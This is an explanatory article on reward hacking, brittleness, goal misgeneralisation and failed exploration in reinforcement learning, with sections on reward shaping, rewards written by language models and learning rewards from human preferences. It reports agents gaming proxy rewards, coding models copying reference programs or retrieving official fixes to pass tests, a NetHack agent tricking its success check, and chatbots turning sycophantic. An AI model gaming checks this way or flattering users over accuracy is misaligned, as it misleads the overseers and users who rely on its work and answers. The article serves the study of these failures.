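# Reward hacking, brittleness and poor generalisation in reinforcement learning: how the failures arise and what fixes them

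## Reward-driven agents and the ways they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a computer containing a software project. The environment returns rewards in response to the agent's actions, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Go and chess programs trained this way surpassed the best human players. Engineers have since used the method to control plasma in fusion reactors and to teach language models mathematics and programming.

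Reward-driven agents fail in similar ways across very different tasks. Some score highly without completing the task. Others do the task in training but, in new settings, break down or use their skills to pursue a different goal. Many never learn much. These failures have different causes and remedies, so anyone who trains an agent has to identify which one has occurred before trying to fix it.

### How an agent learns from reward

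At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints or the text of a conversation so far. It chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard notation $\pi$ for the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In deep reinforcement learning, which almost every case below involves, the policy is a neural network.

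An agent that grabbed the largest immediate reward would play chess badly, since a good sacrifice pays off many moves later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the best policy is the one with the highest average return. At the usual value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than 0.01%. Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, treats $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective planning horizon, which is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, one algorithm was too short-sighted when $\gamma$ was below 0.99 and unstable when it was above, while a simulated swimmer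 needed a longer horizon. Researchers usually judge agents on total undiscounted reward, so training optimises a slightly different quantity from the one they measure.

Learning starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. In one common family of algorithms, the agent runs its policy many times, compares the returns, and adjusts the network to make actions followed by better-than-usual returns more likely. The adjusted policy then gathers the next batch of experience. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home robot that learns to put a mug in the sink from positive rewards for getting closer and negative rewards for breaking the mug.

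In supervised learning, each training example comes with its answer, but a reinforcement learning agent is never told which action was correct. This makes learning slow. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calculated that one of the best Atari agents of the time needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match typical human scores on games that most people pick up in minutes. The lack of answers also means that the agent depends on its own behaviour for data, so it can't reinforce a good action it never tries.

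### Why the computed reward is almost always a proxy

The reward is computed many times during training, so it has to be quick to compute. The designer's intended objective seldom is. When it isn't, training relies on a proxy reward, a substitute that usually rises and falls with the objective.

Sometimes a program can easily detect when an agent achieves the true objective, but the agent almost never does. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives an agent nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly reward the game score instead, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely.

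Other objectives, such as an appropriately polite tone of conversation, are hard to write down at all. Still others depend on things the agent can't observe directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that can observe the office only through its camera. If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by blocking the camera. Thorough human inspection would catch this but is impractical to repeat at every step of training. A simpler measure, such as the amount of bleach used, tracks cleaning well under ordinary conditions, but it stops doing so once rewarding it gives the agent a reason to pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

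*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists proxies used for language models: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

In a two-player board game, however, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is the objective itself. Irpan listed a clean, ungameable reward like this among the conditions that the field's successes tended to share, but few tasks outside games have one.

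### How the catalogue of failures grew

Amodei and colleagues gave the subject much of its vocabulary. They sorted machine learning accidents by their source. A designer may write down the wrong objective, causing harmful side effects or reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly through behaviour the designer did not intend. The right objective may take too many resources to check often. Or the objective may be right, but the agent may explore dangerously while learning or meet conditions unlike those of its training. Most of their illustrations featured a fictional cleaning robot, and they described earlier work on reward hacking as mostly theoretical. But real cases were appearing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* described a racing boat that collected points instead of finishing the race, an example that has circulated ever since.

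In an essay of February 2018, Irpan, a working researcher, added more examples of failures and admitted that several were second-hand. Two months later Victoria Krakovna merged the separate lists into one public spreadsheet of about 30 examples, open to contributions. By April 2020 it held around 60, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), whose title is another name for reward hacking. Joel Lehman and colleagues published a similar collection the same year, drawn from artificial life and evolutionary computation, where programs improve by mutation and selection.

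Dharna, Lehman, Krakovna and colleagues wrote the sequel to that collection in August 2026. It presents 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers across machine learning. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews and publications, some with further details from the people concerned. This checking matters because the field had relied largely on anecdotes. Some of the cases are not failures, including the unexpected Go move that helped AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and a quantum-optics experiment that its designer had thought impossible.

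The collection also divides reward hacking into two kinds, according to what needs fixing. Either the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, or the rule is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent get around the task. One project had both problems. Its StarCraft agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, so they let the enemy's shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two kinds is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

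Collections like these show that a kind of failure exists and how varied it is. They are weak evidence of how common it is, because people submit striking examples, such as the boat that drives in circles, and not runs that learned nothing.

### Irpan's ranking, and how far it still holds

Irpan wrote that "Reward hacking is the exception." In Irpan's experience, agents much more often got stuck in a poor solution because they had explored too little or had settled too early on the first behaviour that produced reward. Researchers call this a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a far better one exists.

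Irpan's main example was a simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for forward speed, that ended up travelling on its back. The reward was reasonable for the task, but the agent was bad at earning it. Irpan guesses that the agent first found, through random movement, that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so falling became a habit. A burst of force during a fall would then have produced a backflip, which earned slightly more and also became a habit. By then, wriggling forward upside down would have been easier to discover than getting up and running.

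Chance plays a large part in such outcomes. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, which is about the simplest task of its kind. Only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, differed between runs, yet three of the ten failed. Two years later, Tessler replied that better algorithms and massive parallel computation had largely overcome this instability, at least on the simulated control tasks both had in mind.

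The ranking was one practitioner's judgement, not based on a count of cases, and it used a narrow definition of hacking as a clever solution that beats the intended one. It also concerned agents that mostly began from random behaviour. A language model begins reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge, including how to cheat. *Kevin* (2025) reports an attempt to train models to write fast code for graphics processors. A small model hacked frequently, for instance by copying the reference program it was meant to replace. The researchers traced this to the difficulty of the task. The model could rarely write a correct program, so the copies were likely to be the only attempts that earned any reward.

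The training algorithm then magnified the effect, because it scored each attempt relative to the others in its batch. If one attempt in 16 earns a reward of 1 by copying and the other 15 earn nothing, the copy scores almost four standard deviations above the mean, and training reinforces it strongly. A more capable starting model helped, but on harder tasks it still hacked the reward by optimising trivial operations and leaving the ones worth optimising untouched.

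Irpan had treated hacking and failed exploration as competing for first place in his ranking. In this case failed exploration led to hacking, since an agent that cannot find the intended solution will learn from whatever else earns reward. The problem persists in larger projects. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes software agents that looked up the official fix in a project's version history, or recovered the missing code from leftover copies on the same machine. Irpan's ranking remains a fair guide for a robot controller that learns from scratch, but a poor one for language models working on code, where a rising reward deserves suspicion from the start.

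### Telling the failures apart

In *AGI safety course workbook*, teaching material from Google DeepMind, Shah and Krakovna classify failures by whether the training signal was wrong and whether the system acts competently towards some goal. In reward hacking, the signal was wrong and the system acts competently. In goal misgeneralisation, the signal was right, but the system competently pursues the wrong goal under new conditions. In what they call capability misgeneralisation, here called brittleness, the signal was right, but the system loses its competence. The table below adds the failure that Irpan met most often.

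| Failure | In training | Under new conditions | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High reward, task undone | The fault is already present in training | Watch the behaviour, and score it by a measure that training did not use |
| Brittleness | High reward, task done | Performance collapses and the behaviour serves no evident purpose | Change one condition at a time and see which change breaks it |
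| Goal misgeneralisation | High reward, task done | Skilled behaviour that achieves something else | Ask what the behaviour does achieve, and whether that coincided with the task in training |
| Failure to explore | Low reward, task undone | Low reward, task undone | Repeat with other random seeds, and see whether any attempt ever succeeds |

One agent has shown two of these failures. The agent, described in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it shared the map with an expert that visited them in the right order, and it learned that following the expert earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert just as skilfully, pursuing the wrong goal even though it could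 observe that its reward had turned negative. In another test, reported in the accompanying paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map.

The negative reward also rules out hacking. When an agent does something odd, the designer can calculate what that behaviour would have earned under the training reward. The racing boat earned more by circling for points than it would have by finishing, so its reward was at fault. An agent that runs to where a coin used to be, the standard case from *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), earns nothing for doing so. A video of the behaviour may not show whether it is hacking without the reward function, so the workbook's quiz allows the answer "it depends".

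Low reward is harder to interpret. The runner on its back collected some reward, so its training curve would have looked like modest progress. A curve that never rises may also result from a programming error, badly chosen settings or bad luck, and Irpan admitted he couldn't tell which from the result alone. Two or more failures can also occur together, as the graphics-processor project showed.

### Engineering faults, or a consequence of maximising?

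Researchers disagree about what causes these failures and how to fix them. Some see them as engineering mistakes, such as a careless reward, an exploitable simulator bug or too narrow a range of training conditions, which better rewards, environments and tests will fix. Krakovna and colleagues lean towards this view of the cause. They attribute specification gaming to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", though they expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve. Others think the problem is maximisation itself. They argue that any proxy will diverge from the intended objective under enough optimisation pressure, so the lasting remedy is to limit maximisation or give the agent a different kind of objective.

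Amodei and colleagues fall between the two. They argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that an agent can only partly observe, and do not merely show the incompetence of individual designers. Yet most of the remedies they proposed would protect or improve the reward and leave the agent maximising it. Goal misgeneralisation does not fit neatly into either camp, because it can arise even when the reward in training was correct.

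## Writing a reward function by hand

Designers often write the reward function themselves, and they first have to choose between a sparse reward and a shaped one. An agent gets a sparse reward only when it succeeds, for example +1 for finishing a boat race within a set time and 0 otherwise. This is close to the intended objective, but, like a win in NetHack, the reward may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, such as points for passing a checkpoint. The agent then gets feedback from its first attempts, but it may learn to collect the smaller rewards without ever succeeding.

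### How agents exploit hand-written scores

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way round the track and did not finish, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues point out that the layout mattered as much as the scoring. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the agent would probably not have circled, so reading the reward function alone would not have revealed the problem.

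The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover and the NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels exploited the same weakness. In each case, the designers rewarded an event that normally leads towards success, and the agent found a way to repeat it.

Sometimes the intended goal earns less than another behaviour and is also harder to find. In the Atari game Kangaroo, according to the manual, the player's goal is to rescue a joey at the top of the screen. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of modified Atari games, reports that punching monkeys earns 4.5 times as much as the rescue. Agents trained on the normal game averaged 1,838 points. When the researchers removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, these agents scored nothing, while human players' average rose from 2,344 to 12,200. Agents trained without monkeys from the start also scored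 nothing. They learned to reach the joey only when the researchers also started them on randomly chosen floors, some of them close to it, so correcting the score alone would not have been enough.

Other exploits don't involve repeating an action. Irpan describes a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained in 2017 to pick up a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they based part of the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent tipped the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Paulus and colleagues, at Salesforce, had a similar problem when they trained a summariser to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries. The summariser got their highest ROUGE score with strings of broken sentences, and they ended up using a different model.

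Penalties can be exploited too. One of Irpan's colleagues was training an agent to navigate a room, and each attempt ended if the agent walked out of bounds. Because penalties were frequent and positive reward was too hard to reach, the agent learned to leave at once and score zero. If an agent loses 1 point at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying for ever is worth −100, so leaving is the best option it has found. Irpan heard this second-hand and had not seen a video, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. A large enough penalty for leaving would have removed the incentive, but it would not have helped the agent find the positive reward.

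### Why circling can be worth more than finishing

A small example shows how sensible-looking rewards add up to the wrong behaviour. Suppose a boat can finish its race 10 steps from now and win a prize of 10. It can also circle for ever past a target that pays 1 every 5 steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, finishing is worth

$$10\gamma^{10} = 10 \times 0.904 = 9.04$$

and circling is worth

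$$\gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{15} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^5}{1-\gamma^5} = \frac{0.951}{0.049} = 19.4$$

Circling earns more than twice as much reward as taking the prize, even though the prize is ten times the bonus. A better learning algorithm would only find this strategy more reliably.

Whether the boat should finish or circle also depends on the discount factor, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, finishing is worth 3.49 and circling 1.44, so the boat should finish. When $\gamma$ is 0.999, finishing is worth 9.90 and circling 199, so it should circle. Shrinking the bonus is therefore a fragile remedy. A bonus below 0.47 is small enough to make finishing better when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but the bonus has to be below 0.05 when $\gamma$ is 0.999. Rewarding each target only once is safer, provided that the agent can observe which targets it has already hit.

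### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem while training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the case to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move has a reward of −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

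Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

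The agent thus gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses that reward when it returns. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged needs only one sum. Starting from state $s_0$, the discounted total of the shaping rewards over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

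The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, because $\gamma^n$ does. If the attempt ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, which also removes the last term. The shaping rewards therefore add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Since every policy starts from the same state, shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Klassen notes that policies that were nearly the best also remain so.

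In the boat example, suppose the designer replaces the bonus for hitting the target with potential-based shaping and gives the starting state a potential of 2. A lap of 5 steps brings the boat back to that state, so the shaping rewards for the lap come to $2\gamma^5 - 2$, or about −0.1, whatever the potentials of the states in between. Circling for ever is worth −2, while finishing is worth 9.04 − 2, or 7.04. The boat should therefore finish, and the margin of 9.04 is the same as it would be with the prize alone.

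The designer still has to choose the potentials. Ideally, each state's potential would equal the best policy's return from that state. This would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. A rough estimate can still help. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a reasonable estimate of the remaining penalty. A poor estimate may slow learning, but it can't make circling the best policy.

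In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the condition is that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. According to the slides, the general version of this condition is both necessary and sufficient. A designer who wants a guarantee that holds in any environment must therefore use potentials, although a different bonus may be harmless in a particular environment. Many exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, are not based on potentials and so lack this guarantee.

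Shaping preserves the best policy for the underlying reward even when that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, the underlying reward was the points for targets. If the bonus in the boat example is also part of the underlying reward, shaping with a starting potential of 2 lowers both totals by 2, from 19.4 and 9.04 to 17.4 and 7.04, and circling still wins by the same margin. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy. According to a University of Queensland textbook, the usual condition for convergence is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and no deep reinforcement learning run comes close to that. Potential-based shaping is still a sound way to speed up learning once the underlying reward is right.

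### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Most practical tasks have several conflicting aims, and the designer has to combine them into one number. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three kinds of mistake designers make in doing this. The weights are wrong when the proxy reward includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance. The concept is wrong when the proxy measures something different from what the designer cares about, such as average traffic speed instead of average commute time. The scope is wrong when the proxy covers only some of the places or times that matter. For instance, a city that monitors congestion only on highways may push traffic onto local streets.

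They built nine flawed proxies of these kinds across four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a second reward representing the intended objective. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the intended objective, usually while scoring higher on the proxy.

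| Error | Example from the traffic task | Proxies that lowered the intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Lane changes incur too small a penalty | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed replaces commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | The proxy measures speed only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

In four of the five, performance on the intended objective fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the clearest case, cars had to join a highway from a slip road. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its reward was the average speed of all of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road, so the people in those cars never got to work. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the slip road.

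A designer who tested only small networks would have seen no sign of this. Checking that the proxy and the objective usually rise and fall together would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues measured that correlation for agents early in training and again at their highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the later agents but still strongly positive in most cases, including cases where the agents hacked the reward.

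The researchers made the proxies faulty on purpose, so these results don't show how often hand-written rewards fail. They also decided what counted as the intended objective, and two of those decisions are open to dispute. In the epidemic task, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. They failed only on political cost, which the proxy left out. In the diabetes task, agents with larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, at $0.32 a unit of insulin and $1,350 a visit to the emergency room. Many doctors would call that a success, although it is a failure for a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment.

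Network size is also only one way to make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement did no harm as networks grew, but did harm when training ran longer. In another version, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's normal score as the intended objective. Larger networks did better on both the proxy and the intended objective, because they steered better, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints. A flawed proxy can therefore be harmless over the whole range that a designer tests.

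When the intended objective is impractical to measure, the designer could look for unusual behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues compared a new agent's choices with those of a smaller network they trusted in the same situations. On at least one task, each of their detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, and random guessing would achieve 50%.

### Tuning by trial and error

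Designers tend to write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had used some form of trial and error. Only one of the ten papers reviewed fully specified the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt. Such omissions matter because, as the boat example shows, changing the discount factor alone can reverse which behaviour is best.

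Patching a reward function can replace one exploit with another. Irpan heard of a simulated robot hand whose designer wanted it to hammer in a nail and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail instead. The designer then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how experts write reward functions and found two problems. The first is overfitting, where an expert keeps adjusting the reward until one learning algorithm with one set of settings performs well. That reward may then work badly with another algorithm. The second is that experts tend to judge how good each action is by itself, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards. Bonuses of 1 for a target and 10 for finishing look reasonable when compared with each other,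 but the fault appears only when someone adds up the returns.

A designer can make some of these checks before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function matches a person's preferences between ways of behaving. Anyone shown the two boats would prefer the one that finishes, but the reward function gives the circling one a higher score, so the comparison would expose the fault. The measure depends on the person's stated preferences being accurate, and it can't flag behaviour that nobody thought to include in the comparison.

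The choice of test cases therefore matters, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses a program to search for environments likely to expose faults in a driving reward. The most useful environments often did not look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The search led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty, although the designer was simulated, with true preferences that the researchers had fixed in advance. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues go further by having the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, which changes the agent's objective as well as the reward.

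### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to do this trial and error. The best-known system is Eureka, introduced that year by Ma, Liang and colleagues. It gives a language model a description of the task and information about the environment, and the model writes several candidate reward functions as code. Eureka trains an agent on each candidate, keeps the reward that produced the best agent, and gives the model a record of how the value of each part of that reward changed during training. The model then revises the reward. In one round for a simulated robot that had to press a button, the best of eight candidates produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

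*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, states the problem these systems solve as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy produced by training on $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the score the designer uses to judge that policy. An agent can hack $R$, as the racing boat did, but the search can also hack $F$ by selecting rewards that produce agents that score well and behave badly. Automation speeds up the search for $R$, but somebody still has to supply $F$.

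Later systems differ mainly in how they search and where $F$ comes from. RF-Agent (2025) searches a tree of candidate reward functions, while REvolve (2025) keeps a population of them and can rank the resulting agents by human preference. In RDA (2026), a model that can interpret images rates how well each agent completed the task. CARD (2025) saves computing time by first checking whether a candidate ranks earlier successful attempts above failed ones.

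The researchers compared six published systems on four collections of simulated tasks, giving each the same amount of training. REvolve did best on three of the four, but the others differed little. Of 30 design features tested separately, only four clearly helped. These were simple, such as keeping the version of the agent from the point in training when its own reward peaked. More rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, which can correct what Pan and colleagues call wrong weights but will rarely fix a wrong concept.

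Rewards written by language models typically score far higher than those written by people. To find out whether the agents also behaved better, two of the researchers watched videos of them and rated whether each had completed the task and done so in the way they expected. Their ratings of completion closely matched the scores on simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.26 on tasks with a simulated humanoid robot and 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient. One agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

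The hand-written rewards that served as the score were partly to blame. On the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the available score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained agents, so the problem was not merely a quirk of training. The study was small, with only two raters, and their ratings correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). On the humanoid tasks, however, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were zero, so the raters had little to disagree about.

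Language models can also supply a better objective than a game's own. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents normally learn to shoot enemies. Delfosse and colleagues asked a language model to write a reward for rescuing divers instead, and agents learned from it. But a more helpful reward can lead an agent to faults that weaker agents never reached. Klissarov and colleagues trained a network on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress in the game NetHack, and used the network's output as a reward. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed at it, but their agent succeeded in 40% of attempts.

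Klissarov's team examined their agent's play and found that it had stayed on the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which made its character hallucinate, so that every monster kept changing appearance. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. According to Dharna and colleagues, no earlier algorithm tested on the task had found this exploit. Klissarov's team suspected that the new reward had made their agent better at exploring.

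None of these results suggests that agents hack rewards written by language models less than rewards written by people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger systems will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour, unless the search also optimises how the agent does the task. Hardly anyone can write a formula for natural walking or a gentle touch, though most people recognise both when they see them.

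## Learning the reward from human judgements

A person who can't write a formula for a backflip can still say which of two attempts looks more like one. Preference learning builds a reward from such judgements. People compare examples of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The agent then trains on the reward model's predictions instead of a hand-written score. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become a standard way to train chatbots.

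### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that later work adapted. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the program cuts clips of one or two seconds from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or skips the pair.
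3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices made so far.
4. The agent trains to maximise the reward that the model predicts, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum is the clip's score. To turn two scores into a predicted choice, Christiano and colleagues used a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

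$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of clips A and B. If the scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point more and to 88% if it scores 2 points more. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

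Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Because people sometimes make mistakes, the researchers assumed that one choice in ten was random, so the predicted probability of any choice never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores.

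### What a few hundred judgements can teach

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues hid the real reward from agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and people saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

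Results on the Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat another that the same algorithm had trained using the game's score as the reward. Overtaking is hard to discover by chance, and people gave credit for any progress towards it. In Qbert, the agent never completed the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds from that game are hard to judge.

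The better argument for the method is that it can teach behaviour for which no reward exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and it produced a much less elegant backflip. They gave the feedback themselves, so their comparison of the two methods is only a demonstration.

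With language models, people compare written replies instead of clips. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers train a model to imitate good answers, sample pairs of its replies, ask people to choose between them, fit a reward model to the choices, and then begin reinforcement learning. This version collects comparisons only once, before the policy starts to change, whereas the original procedure collected them repeatedly.

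### Evaluators who can be fooled or flattered

A reward model trained on mistaken judgements will reward the mistakes. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp to the evaluators, who could not judge depth from a flat picture. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

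Evaluators of text can mistakenly reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing users at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested. The chatbots praised an argument more when users said they liked it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

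To find out whether human judgements were responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of preferences. Whether a reply agreed with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, although people also favoured truthful replies. The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it gave a higher score to a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception than to a bare correction. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

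But agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases that called for correction. They measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two replies, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
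|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma's team analysed, the preference for agreement was much stronger where the user was right. That weakens the claim that people simply like flattery, but a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may still learn a general link between agreement and reward. The Chatbot Arena figures also show a strong preference for agreement in one of the places where agreement does the most harm.

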